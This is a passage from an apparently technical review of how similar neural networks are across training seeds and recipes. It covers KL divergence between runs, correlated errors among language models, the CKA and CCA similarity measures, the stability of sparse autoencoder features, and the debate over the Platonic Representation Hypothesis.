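KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens drawn from p using a code designed for q. The two networks in the first section both predict "cat", but one gives 51 per cent to "cat" and 49 to "dog", while the other gives 99 and 1. Churn on this image is zero, but the divergence is 2.26 bits from the first network to the second and 0.89 bits in the other direction. The first figure is larger because the second network gives very little probability to "dog", while the first gives it almost as much as "cat".

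Fehlauer and colleagues measured the average KL divergence between runs of the same size in the PolyPythias collection. They used five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. The divergence went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they differ little from one another.
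2. From step 16 to 256, they rapidly become more alike as they learn how common each token is. At this stage they largely ignore the preceding text.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they rapidly grow apart as they begin to use context, each in a different way.
4. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest ones hardly do and finish about as far apart as they started.

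The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the runs were growing apart. Similarly, two walkers who set out together for a town can both get closer to it while moving away from each other, if they approach it from different sides. The fourth phase begins as the models get better at using earlier parts of a long text, an improvement that often accompanies the formation of induction heads (attention components that continue repeated patterns). The timing alone doesn't establish that induction heads bring the runs together.

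Learning-rate warm-up may also explain some of the early pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because the three smallest models share a learning rate and still behave differently. The phases also appeared on BLiMP, the grammar test, and the last two appeared in the MultiBERTs, whose checkpoints start too late to show the others. The five runs include seed 3, one of the two unstable runs at 410 million parameters, so the largest models may look less alike than ordinary runs of that size would.

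The average conceals large differences between tokens. Runs end up with similar predictions on common tokens, but on rare ones their predictions differ more than they did before training. Runs also agree more on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. This could be explained by the frequency of function words alone, but a regression that included both frequency and word class still supported the main pattern. Among verbs, runs agree less on forms such as "running" and "taken" than on simple present and past forms.

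The divergence varied widely between tokens. It was 0.013 for the word ending "ptions", about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the range, and 2.87 for "LEY". Common tokens dominate any average over ordinary text, so two runs can have a low average divergence and still give very different probabilities to names or technical terms.

Grammar tests show a similar pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the highest and lowest seed was only 0.020, but in a tenth of cases the gap was 0.160 or more. Reporting only the median would miss the cases where the conclusion depends on the seed. The least stable phenomena also tended to have low accuracy.

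Unlike KL divergence, correlation can miss a difference in confidence. Suppose two models predict tokens only from how common each one is, and one model spreads its probabilities more evenly than the other. The probabilities they give to a series of tokens will rise and fall together, so they will correlate almost perfectly even though the distributions differ. Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence partly for this reason. Their token-by-token version requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

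### How large the divergence between seeds is

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, avoided this restriction by comparing the probabilities of whole texts. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 texts, which average 972 bytes.
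2. For each text, subtract one model's value from the other's.
3. Take half the variance of these differences across texts as an estimate of the KL divergence, and divide by the average text length.

The result is in bits per byte, a byte being roughly one English character.

| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
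| Different seeds, 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia model | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after storing weights in 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Before and after storing weights in 4 bits | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs across model types | 2.2 |

The last six rows give medians, except the one on Pythia sizes. A model type is a family such as Llama 2 or Mistral. The figure for seeds comes from seven runs, because Kishino and colleagues left out the unstable seeds 3 and 4. A value of 0.1 bits per byte corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 bits in the difference between two runs' log-probabilities for a text that takes about 690 bits to encode.

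By this measure, a new seed changes a model much less than fine-tuning or a change of model family does, and even less than storing the weights less precisely. These comparisons are rough because the rows involve different models, and only the seed comparison is limited to 410-million-parameter models. The texts also come from the Pile, which the Pythia models trained on. Runs may look particularly alike on this text, and the scale could differ on other kinds.

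A divergence of 2.2 bits per byte is three times the 0.71 bits per byte that the texts themselves contain, so it is safer to use the largest values to rank differences than to treat them as literal code lengths. The method also ignores any constant difference between models. If one model gave every text exactly half the probability that the other did, the estimated divergence would be zero.

The same measurements show why distances between weights exaggerate changes in behaviour. Late in training, the squared distance between a model's current and earlier weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence between the predictions grew only as about the 0.2 power of that number. At those rates, ten times as many steps give ten times the squared distance but only about 1.6 times the divergence.

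### Errors that models from different recipes share

Models from different companies may differ in data, architecture and size as well as seed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still make the same errors. They used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 71 on another, HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Using only these questions prevents shared correct answers from inflating the agreement.

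On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Every pair on the leaderboard agreed more often than random choices would, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM.

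Shared origins explain some of this agreement. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models shared more errors even after controlling for these factors. On HELM, the regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 per cent of the questions both get wrong, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74 per cent.

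Kim and colleagues suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, but the pattern could also come from the questions. A weak model misses many easy questions, often for idiosyncratic reasons, whereas a strong model's errors are mostly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to fail together, because they would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and can't separate these possibilities. The result therefore shows that accurate models fail together more often, but not that they reach their answers in the same way.

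When one model grades another using its own answers as the key, it marks their shared mistakes as correct. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges in this way overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a more demanding baseline. They asked 38 models each question from ten benchmarks five times. They estimated how often a pair would choose the same wrong answer by chance from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on each question. If most models choose the same wrong option, the expected agreement rises, so a pair's agreement on it counts for less.

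They also split shared failure into two parts. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and the second is how often their answers match when both are wrong. For the two classifiers at the start of this section, at least one is wrong on 14 per cent of inputs and both are wrong on 6 per cent, so the first part is 0.43. If they choose the same wrong answer on half of the inputs they both get wrong, the second is 0.5. The product, about 0.21, is the share of inputs with at least one error on which both models give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

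Tieman and Markou then tested whether models' ordinary replies predict which pairs make the same mistakes. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than separately, allowing for length and character frequency. Replies that share more structure compress better together. Pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22.

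The effect became somewhat stronger when each model's own average level was removed from the comparison, which suggests that shared failure depends on the particular pair as well as on how good each model is. The effect also appeared in groups of five models that answer by majority vote. Groups chosen for structurally different replies gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy.

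## Comparing internal representations

Two networks that give the same answers may still reach them differently, as the toy networks in the first section did. To compare them internally, researchers give both networks the same n inputs and record the outputs of one layer in each. This produces two tables, X and Y, each with a row for every input and a column for every unit in the layer. The difficulty is deciding which differences between the tables matter. The order of the columns is irrelevant because of permutation symmetry.

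### Matching single units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for matching units in different networks. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different initializations, and all four had an accuracy between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent. The design was close to AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers (layers whose units each detect a small pattern anywhere in the image). For each unit in one network, they calculated how strongly its responses correlated with those of every unit in the same layer of another network, and kept the highest correlation.

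Some units had nearly perfect counterparts and others had none. The share of units with no match above 0.5 was 17 per cent in the first layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. Forcing every unit to have its own partner made the poor matches much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may cover the variety of human faces with six units while the other uses five, which leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

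Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted a unit fairly well, and in the second, an average of 2.5 units did nearly as well as all of them. In these layers, the networks seem to represent much the same information but divide it differently among their units. The third to fifth layers were hard to predict even from all the units of the other network. Their representations may differ, or the fitting may have failed, and Li and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

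### Which differences to ignore

A layer of two units might produce (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) for four inputs. Subtracting each unit's average, the usual first step, gives the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If another network's layer holds the same points rotated by 45 degrees, the distances between inputs are the same, and the next layer can undo the rotation with suitable weights. But each unit correlates at only about 0.71 with its best match in the other network. A unit whose signal is spread evenly over four units of the other network would correlate at 0.5 with each of them. The signals of some unmatched units in the image classifiers may therefore be present in the other network, but spread over several units.

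For this reason, most measures ignore rotation. Klabunde and colleagues point out that this is wrong when the axes themselves have meaning, as in word representations where one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

Researchers disagree more about whether to ignore stretching as well. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for ignoring every invertible linear transformation, which includes stretching one direction more than another. If such a transformation A turns X into XA, replacing the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W keeps the output the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues raise two objections in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). First, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a measure gives practically any representation the same score, because some linear transformation turns any one into any other. Second, the variance along each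 direction carries information. Networks trained from different initializations develop similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent tends to learn along such directions first.

### Canonical correlation and CKA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores stretching. It looks for the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other:

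ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weightings a and b

It then finds the next most correlated pair, with correlation ρ₂, among sums uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until it has one correlation for each of the p₁ units in the narrower layer. A common summary is the mean squared correlation, (ρ₁² + … + ρ²ₚ₁) / p₁.

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, ignores rotation and overall scale but not uneven stretching:

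CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and each column of X and Y has mean zero. CKA can also be computed by comparing inputs instead of units. For each network, the similarity of every pair of inputs is recorded in a table as the dot product of their rows. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors. Because each table compares inputs only within one network, the two layers don't need matching units or equal widths.

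For the four points above, XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A rotated copy has exactly the same table of input similarities, so its CKA with the original is 1. Now suppose the copy is three times as wide along the first axis, with points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The diagonal of YᵀY is then 18 and 2, and that of YᵀX is 6 and 2, so

CKA = (6² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) × √(18² + 2²)) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78

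Canonical correlation still gives 1, because each column of the stretched copy correlates perfectly with a column of the original.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for choosing between similarity measures. They trained ten small convolutional networks, differing only in initialization, on CIFAR-10. For each layer of one network, they looked for the layer of another network with the highest similarity score. Under a good measure, this should be the layer at the same depth. Guessing among the nine candidate layers would succeed about 11 per cent of the time.

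| Measure | Corresponding layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA (CCA on the largest directions only), mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA without the division by scale | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

This result made CKA the standard measure, but the test only requires the matching layer to score higher than the others. A measure that gave 0.6 to the matching layer and 0.5 to all the rest would pass perfectly, so passing the test is little evidence of how similar the matching layers are.

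CCA also did well when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models built as Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. CCA's mean squared correlation found the corresponding layer in 88 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on where in the layer they recorded the representation. Linear CKA found it in 74 to 96 per cent, and did worse than CCA at three of the four recording points. The Transformer layers all had the same width, and the test used 75,804 word fragments as inputs. Much of CCA's failure on the image classifiers may be due to layers of unequal width and too few inputs for so many units.

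The image classifiers had much higher CKA with each other than with untrained networks, which serve as a baseline for comparison. Their early layers even resembled those of networks trained on CIFAR-100. But the similarity was concentrated in the directions of largest variance. In the second-to-last layer, which has 64 units, two networks shared about 10 directions, which is also the number of categories in CIFAR-10.

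### Where CKA misleads

Linear CKA gives more weight to directions with higher variance, so it can miss a low-variance direction that later layers use. Suppose a layer has one unit that varies between −10 and 10 and another that varies between −1 and 1, on four inputs arranged like those above. Deleting the second unit leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the original layer and the altered one, even if the next layer uses that unit to tell two categories apart.

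*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested measures on this kind of deletion and on whether they track differences in accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while an older method, orthogonal Procrustes, did consistently well. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared distances that remain. In the stretched example, two points are each off by 2, so the total is 2² + 2² = 8. Procrustes doesn't square the variances as CKA does, so the directions with the most variance dominate it less.

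A single unusual input can also distort the score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) derives how the CKA between a representation and a copy of it changes when some of the copy's points move far away together. In the four-point example, moving (1, 0) further and further out lowers the score towards 0.47. With more inputs the limit is lower, but the outlier must be further away to bring the score close to it. For 10,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 directions, one point 100 times as far out as a typical point would reduce the CKA from 1 to about 0.1. The score can fall like this without any change in the network's outputs, if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift.

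Outliers can also raise the score. Davari and colleagues cite a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that high CKA between the late layers of large networks came from a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. Researchers should therefore check whether a score changes much when they remove a few extreme inputs. Davari and colleagues also developed a training procedure that can make a network's CKA with another network high or low with little change in its behaviour.

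Even the ordinary symmetries of a network can lower CKA. In the two-unit layer, rescaling one ReLU unit by 3 produces the threefold stretch, so two networks that compute the same function have a CKA of 0.78. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, stretching one unit far enough lowers the score to 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks with the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero, and notes that duplicated units also affect the score. A low CKA therefore doesn't prove that two runs work differently. Stitching directly tests a separate question, whether the later layers of one network can use what the other produces.

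CKA is biased upwards when there are too few inputs. Every input is perfectly similar to itself in both networks, and these self-comparisons make the two similarity tables look alike. If two layers of p units contain only independent random numbers, their CKA on n inputs is about p / (p + n). For 1,000 units, that is 0.91 with 100 inputs, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.09 with 10,000. Correlations between the units of real layers reduce the bias, but it can still reverse a conclusion. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that uncorrected CKA rose when noise was added to a representation or when the inputs of the two networks no longer corresponded. Its main results use a corrected CKA, with a check based on how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

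Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between runs approaches 1 as layers get wider, which is one of the best-known results about width. They used the uncorrected score, and wider layers have more units per input, so some of the rise could come from the bias.

The correction leaves out the self-comparisons, but it can't make CKA exactly right on average. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimate of CKA exists. They recommend a related distance for small samples. If K and L are the two tables of input similarities after centering, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of their matching entries, the squared distance is

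⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

This distance does have an unbiased estimate, and Xiong and colleagues show that the estimate's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Unlike CKA, the distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so if run A is close to run B and B is close to run C, then A can't be far from C. One drawback is that it counts overall scale as a difference, so a layer and a copy with all its values doubled are not at distance zero.

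### Comparing learned features

A single score can't say what two networks have in common. Researchers who want to know often describe a layer by its features, meaning directions that stand for something recognizable, such as legal language or percentages. Single units are poor candidates because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a list of features from a layer's outputs. Given an output h, it computes

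z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z gives the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the SAE's approximation of h. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping nearly all the entries of z at zero, so the SAE approximates each h using only a few of its many thousands of features. The columns of W₂ are the features' directions.

An SAE starts from random weights like any other network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on one language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once using W₁ and once using W₂. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

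Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent. As more SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M, the share of one SAE's features that appeared in at least one other rose slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

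Some unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. An SAE's features are therefore better understood as one useful way of dividing up a layer's activity than as an inventory of what the network contains.

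The amount of overlap depends heavily on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when SAEs had fewer features, were trained for longer, or were of an older type that limits activity with a penalty instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching features was 2 per cent with 5 million tokens, 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. The SAE trained on the least data was only slightly worse than the reference at preserving the model's predictions, so an SAE can reconstruct well without learning the same features as another.

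Later work makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how many of the other SAEs each feature reappeared in. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

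The stable features carried most of the signal. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four of them for every stable feature. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features also responded more often to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments.

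Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of the layer's activity, much as the early layers of the image classifiers represented the same region with different units. In an artificial test, they placed 20 true features in a region with only two dimensions. SAEs with different seeds recovered the region but not the individual features, which reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker because its unstable features still spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and two unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognize one SAE's unstable features from their directions, which worked almost as well on another SAE's.

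### Separating the tool from the networks

Each of these comparisons used a single trained network, so differences between networks caused none of the mismatch. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on each of two language-model runs and finds that the SAEs share 25 per cent of their features. The 75 per cent mismatch would overstate how much the runs differ in what they have learned if two SAEs trained on the same run shared only 30 per cent. In that case, 70 of the 75 points would arise without any change of network, and differences between the runs would account for at most about 5.

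The overlap within one run is thus the ceiling for a comparison between runs. To measure it, a researcher needs several SAEs on each run, all with the same size and training budget. Paulo and Belrose could compare directions because their SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same network. The units of two independent runs have no common order, so a researcher has to match features another way, such as by the inputs that activate them, and must use the same method to measure the ceiling. An untrained network can supply a floor. Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable features when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, although automatic descriptions of those features could still score well.

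Giving every SAE the same seed can create false agreement. Balagansky and colleagues reported good matches between features from neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the developers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on this. Shared seeds could also create false agreement between two chat models that share a base model, because their layers still have much the same coordinates. It is safer to use different seeds and compare only the features that reappear within each network.

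## Whether capable models converge on one representation

It is not very surprising that two runs of the same training recipe produce similar representations, since they differ only in chance events. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input, such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the images and texts in the training data, and the real things are the events that produced them.

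Models can become more similar as they improve and still be too different to replace one another. A similarity score that rises from 0.05 to 0.15 out of 1 is evidence of a trend, but it is still far from full agreement. Much of the dispute about the hypothesis comes from treating evidence that similarity is increasing as evidence that it is high.

### Counting shared neighbours

An image model can't read a caption and a language model can't see a photograph, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to one model and the captions to the other. For each image–caption pair i, they listed the k other pairs whose representations were closest to it, once in each model. If these lists are A(i) and B(i), and there are n pairs, then

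neighbour overlap = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 2 and the item is a beagle. If the image model's nearest items are a poodle and a wolf, and the language model's are a poodle and a cat, the overlap for the beagle is ½. The final score is the average overlap across all items.

The overlap depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. If one model places four inputs at 0, 1, 10 and 12 on a line and another places them at 0, 1, 100 and 102, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both, and the overlap for k = 1 is 1. CKA, which uses all the similarities at once, had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. Huh and colleagues considered it too strict, because the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

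They first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs, with k = 10, after grouping the models by how many of 19 other image tasks they could solve. Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. However, many of the 78 were small networks trained on unusual datasets, some of them synthetic, so these may differ from one another because of their data rather than because they are weak.

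For images and text, the score was the highest overlap between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the score reached only 0.16, which with k = 10 means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

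### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger and more general models should become more alike:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so each new task or type of data narrows the choice.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express it. Two small networks may each settle for a different approximation.
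- **A bias towards simplicity.** A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits. The bias may come from the network itself or from an explicit penalty, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights.

These reasons don't apply to a system built for one narrow purpose, where a shortcut may work better than a general representation of the world. Huh and colleagues also mention another cause of convergence, which is that researchers build similar systems because they share tastes and hardware.

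### How width and depth raise the score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two purely statistical reasons why larger models can also appear more alike.

One reason more capable models can appear to converge is that they are usually wider, and the upward bias of CKA grows with the number of units per input. The widest layers in the original comparison had eight units for every input, a ratio at which even layers of independent random numbers have a CKA of about 0.89. Width doesn't affect the neighbour overlap expected by chance. When inputs are matched at random, each of one model's k neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among the other's, which is 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs.

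The other is depth. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above a typical one. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues, the highest CKA between two unrelated models was larger when each had 128 layers than when each had two.

Their calibration corrects for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on mismatched data:

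1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50. A perfect score of 1 does not change.

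Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corresponding correlation for a score based on Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, as expected for a measure whose chance level is almost the same for every model. A version of CKA that responds mainly to nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are.

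Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. Identical geometry would imply identical neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. The 0.85 figure measures how closely overlap follows capability, and the overlap itself is still low, since calibration can only reduce a score.

### Whether calibration removes a real trend

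Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the order of the steps may be responsible for the loss of the global trend. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer. With randomly matched inputs, its average is

√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

where PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of dimensions in a layer. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and d if the variance is spread evenly over d directions. When the analysis keeps only the highest score, the threshold follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that produced the highest real score.

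Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.50 with an image model and a threshold of 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.29. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.55, but one of its other layers spreads its variance widely and raises the threshold to 0.45, so its calibrated score is only 0.18. The larger model gets a lower calibrated score despite its higher raw score, even if the layer that produced the 0.55 has a low chance level.

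Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over image models.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family.

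This reopens the question of global convergence without settling it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend on how the researcher prepares the representations. The original study cut off extreme values before comparing representations. With that step, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Cutting off extreme values can therefore reverse even the neighbour-overlap trend, which survives calibration.

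### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, so they can be quite different from the item itself. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours in both models only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection in *Back into Plato's Cave* to test whether the agreement would last. The overlap for k = 10 between DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models had much higher overlaps, between 0.35 and 0.62, in the enlarged collections.

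When the dataset has more items, each model's nearest neighbours are better matches, but they differ between the image and language models. The image model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of neighbours compared, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent of items, the overlap between image and language models stayed about the same. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

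The trend with capability also depended on the scale. Among a million items, better language models no longer had more overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the trend returned when k covered the nearest 1 per cent. Newer models weakened the trend further. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original setting. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than the original ones did not follow the earlier trend line. The line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the average of their overlap scores did. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by text prediction or sentence completion. They kept the image model fixed in each comparison, so they did not test what happens when language and image models improve together.

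Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours lie closer in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues partly agree, as they also describe the larger collection as a finer test. The more informative result is how much the loss of overlap depends on which models are compared. Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, with k = 10, and fitted the overlap as a power of the number of items. The typical exponent was −0.57 for an image model and a language model, −0.21 for two image models and −0.01 for two runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. At those rates, a 64-fold increase leaves 9 per cent of the initial overlap between the image and language models, 42 per cent between the two image models and 96 per cent between the two Pythia runs.

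A lack of detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions increase the overlap, and Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. They measured agreement by the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, reaching 51 to 58 per cent of the level between two image models.

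Other results from the same photographs show less of a contrast between coarse and fine agreement. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the level between image models. Between category averages, it was 0.79, or 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. By that measure, fine agreement is hardly worse than coarse agreement, so the evidence for a difference comes mainly from the growing collections.

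### From neighbours to distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole representation and depends on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two properties with a measure that covers the whole representation but does not depend on exact distances. The measure uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For inputs at 0, 1, 10 and 12 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 10, and 10 to 12. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

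After calibration, all 204 pairs of image and language models shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the models. With lengths d₁ and d₂, each measured relative to the model's typical large distance, the credit is

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

A smaller τ is stricter. For lengths that differ by 10 per cent, the credit is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

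| Strictness | Neighbour overlap retained (%) | Tree overlap retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Some decline is inevitable because a stricter formula scores the same mismatch lower. More importantly, the growth with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. This suggests that models do not share exact distances, either locally or across the whole representation.

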